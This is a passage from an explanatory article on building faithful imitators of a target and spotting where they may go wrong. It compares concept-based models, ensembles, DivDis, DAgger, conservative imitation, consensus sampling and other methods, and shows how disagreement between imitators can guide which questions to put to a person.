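Two training runs still end with different weights, but Madsen and colleagues point out that the outputs of both models are explained through the same concepts. They report the developer's own figures, which put Steerling-8B within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

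The design fixes the form of the explanation but not how much each concept contributes. Two runs could both base a decision on "price" and "receipt" but weight them differently, and so disagree about the £40 claim. A shared list of concepts could still help a tester notice this difference before such a claim arrives. It would not reveal every difference, because some of the score falls in the remainder, and Madsen and colleagues warn that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender.

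### What each method needs

The methods differ mainly in how much they require from the target and what they assume instead. In the table, "conservative imitator" means the imitator that acts only where its likely models agree.

| Method | Models needed | Answers from the target | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Several training runs | None to find a disagreement, some to resolve it | The runs make different mistakes |
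| DivDis | One network with several heads | A few, on chosen inputs | Unlabelled inputs include the deciding cases, and some head has the right rule |
| DAgger | One imitator, retrained many times | Many, in situations the imitator reaches | The environment can restart, and early mistakes are affordable |
| Conservative imitator | A full list of possible models | Continuing, but increasingly rare | The true model is on the list |
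| Consensus sampling | Several models with known output probabilities | None | Enough models are safe, and their answers overlap |
| Majority vote | Several training runs | None | Most runs are right on the new input |
| Inspecting internals | One model or more | None | The explanation holds on new inputs, and the developer knows what a faithful copy should rely on |

When the target is a person, the main limit is usually how many questions they can answer, and disagreement among imitators shows which ones to ask. Suppose two imitators differ on 200 of a million new questions and the person has time to answer 200. Asking those 200 settles every disagreement found, whereas 200 questions picked at random would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including even one of them.

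Some random questions are still worth asking, because they can expose errors that both imitators share. If the person confirms the imitators' common answer on 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of shared errors on questions from that source is below about 1 per cent. Neither approach works if the person can't answer reliably. In the vault example, the developer would have to send someone to check on the diamond.
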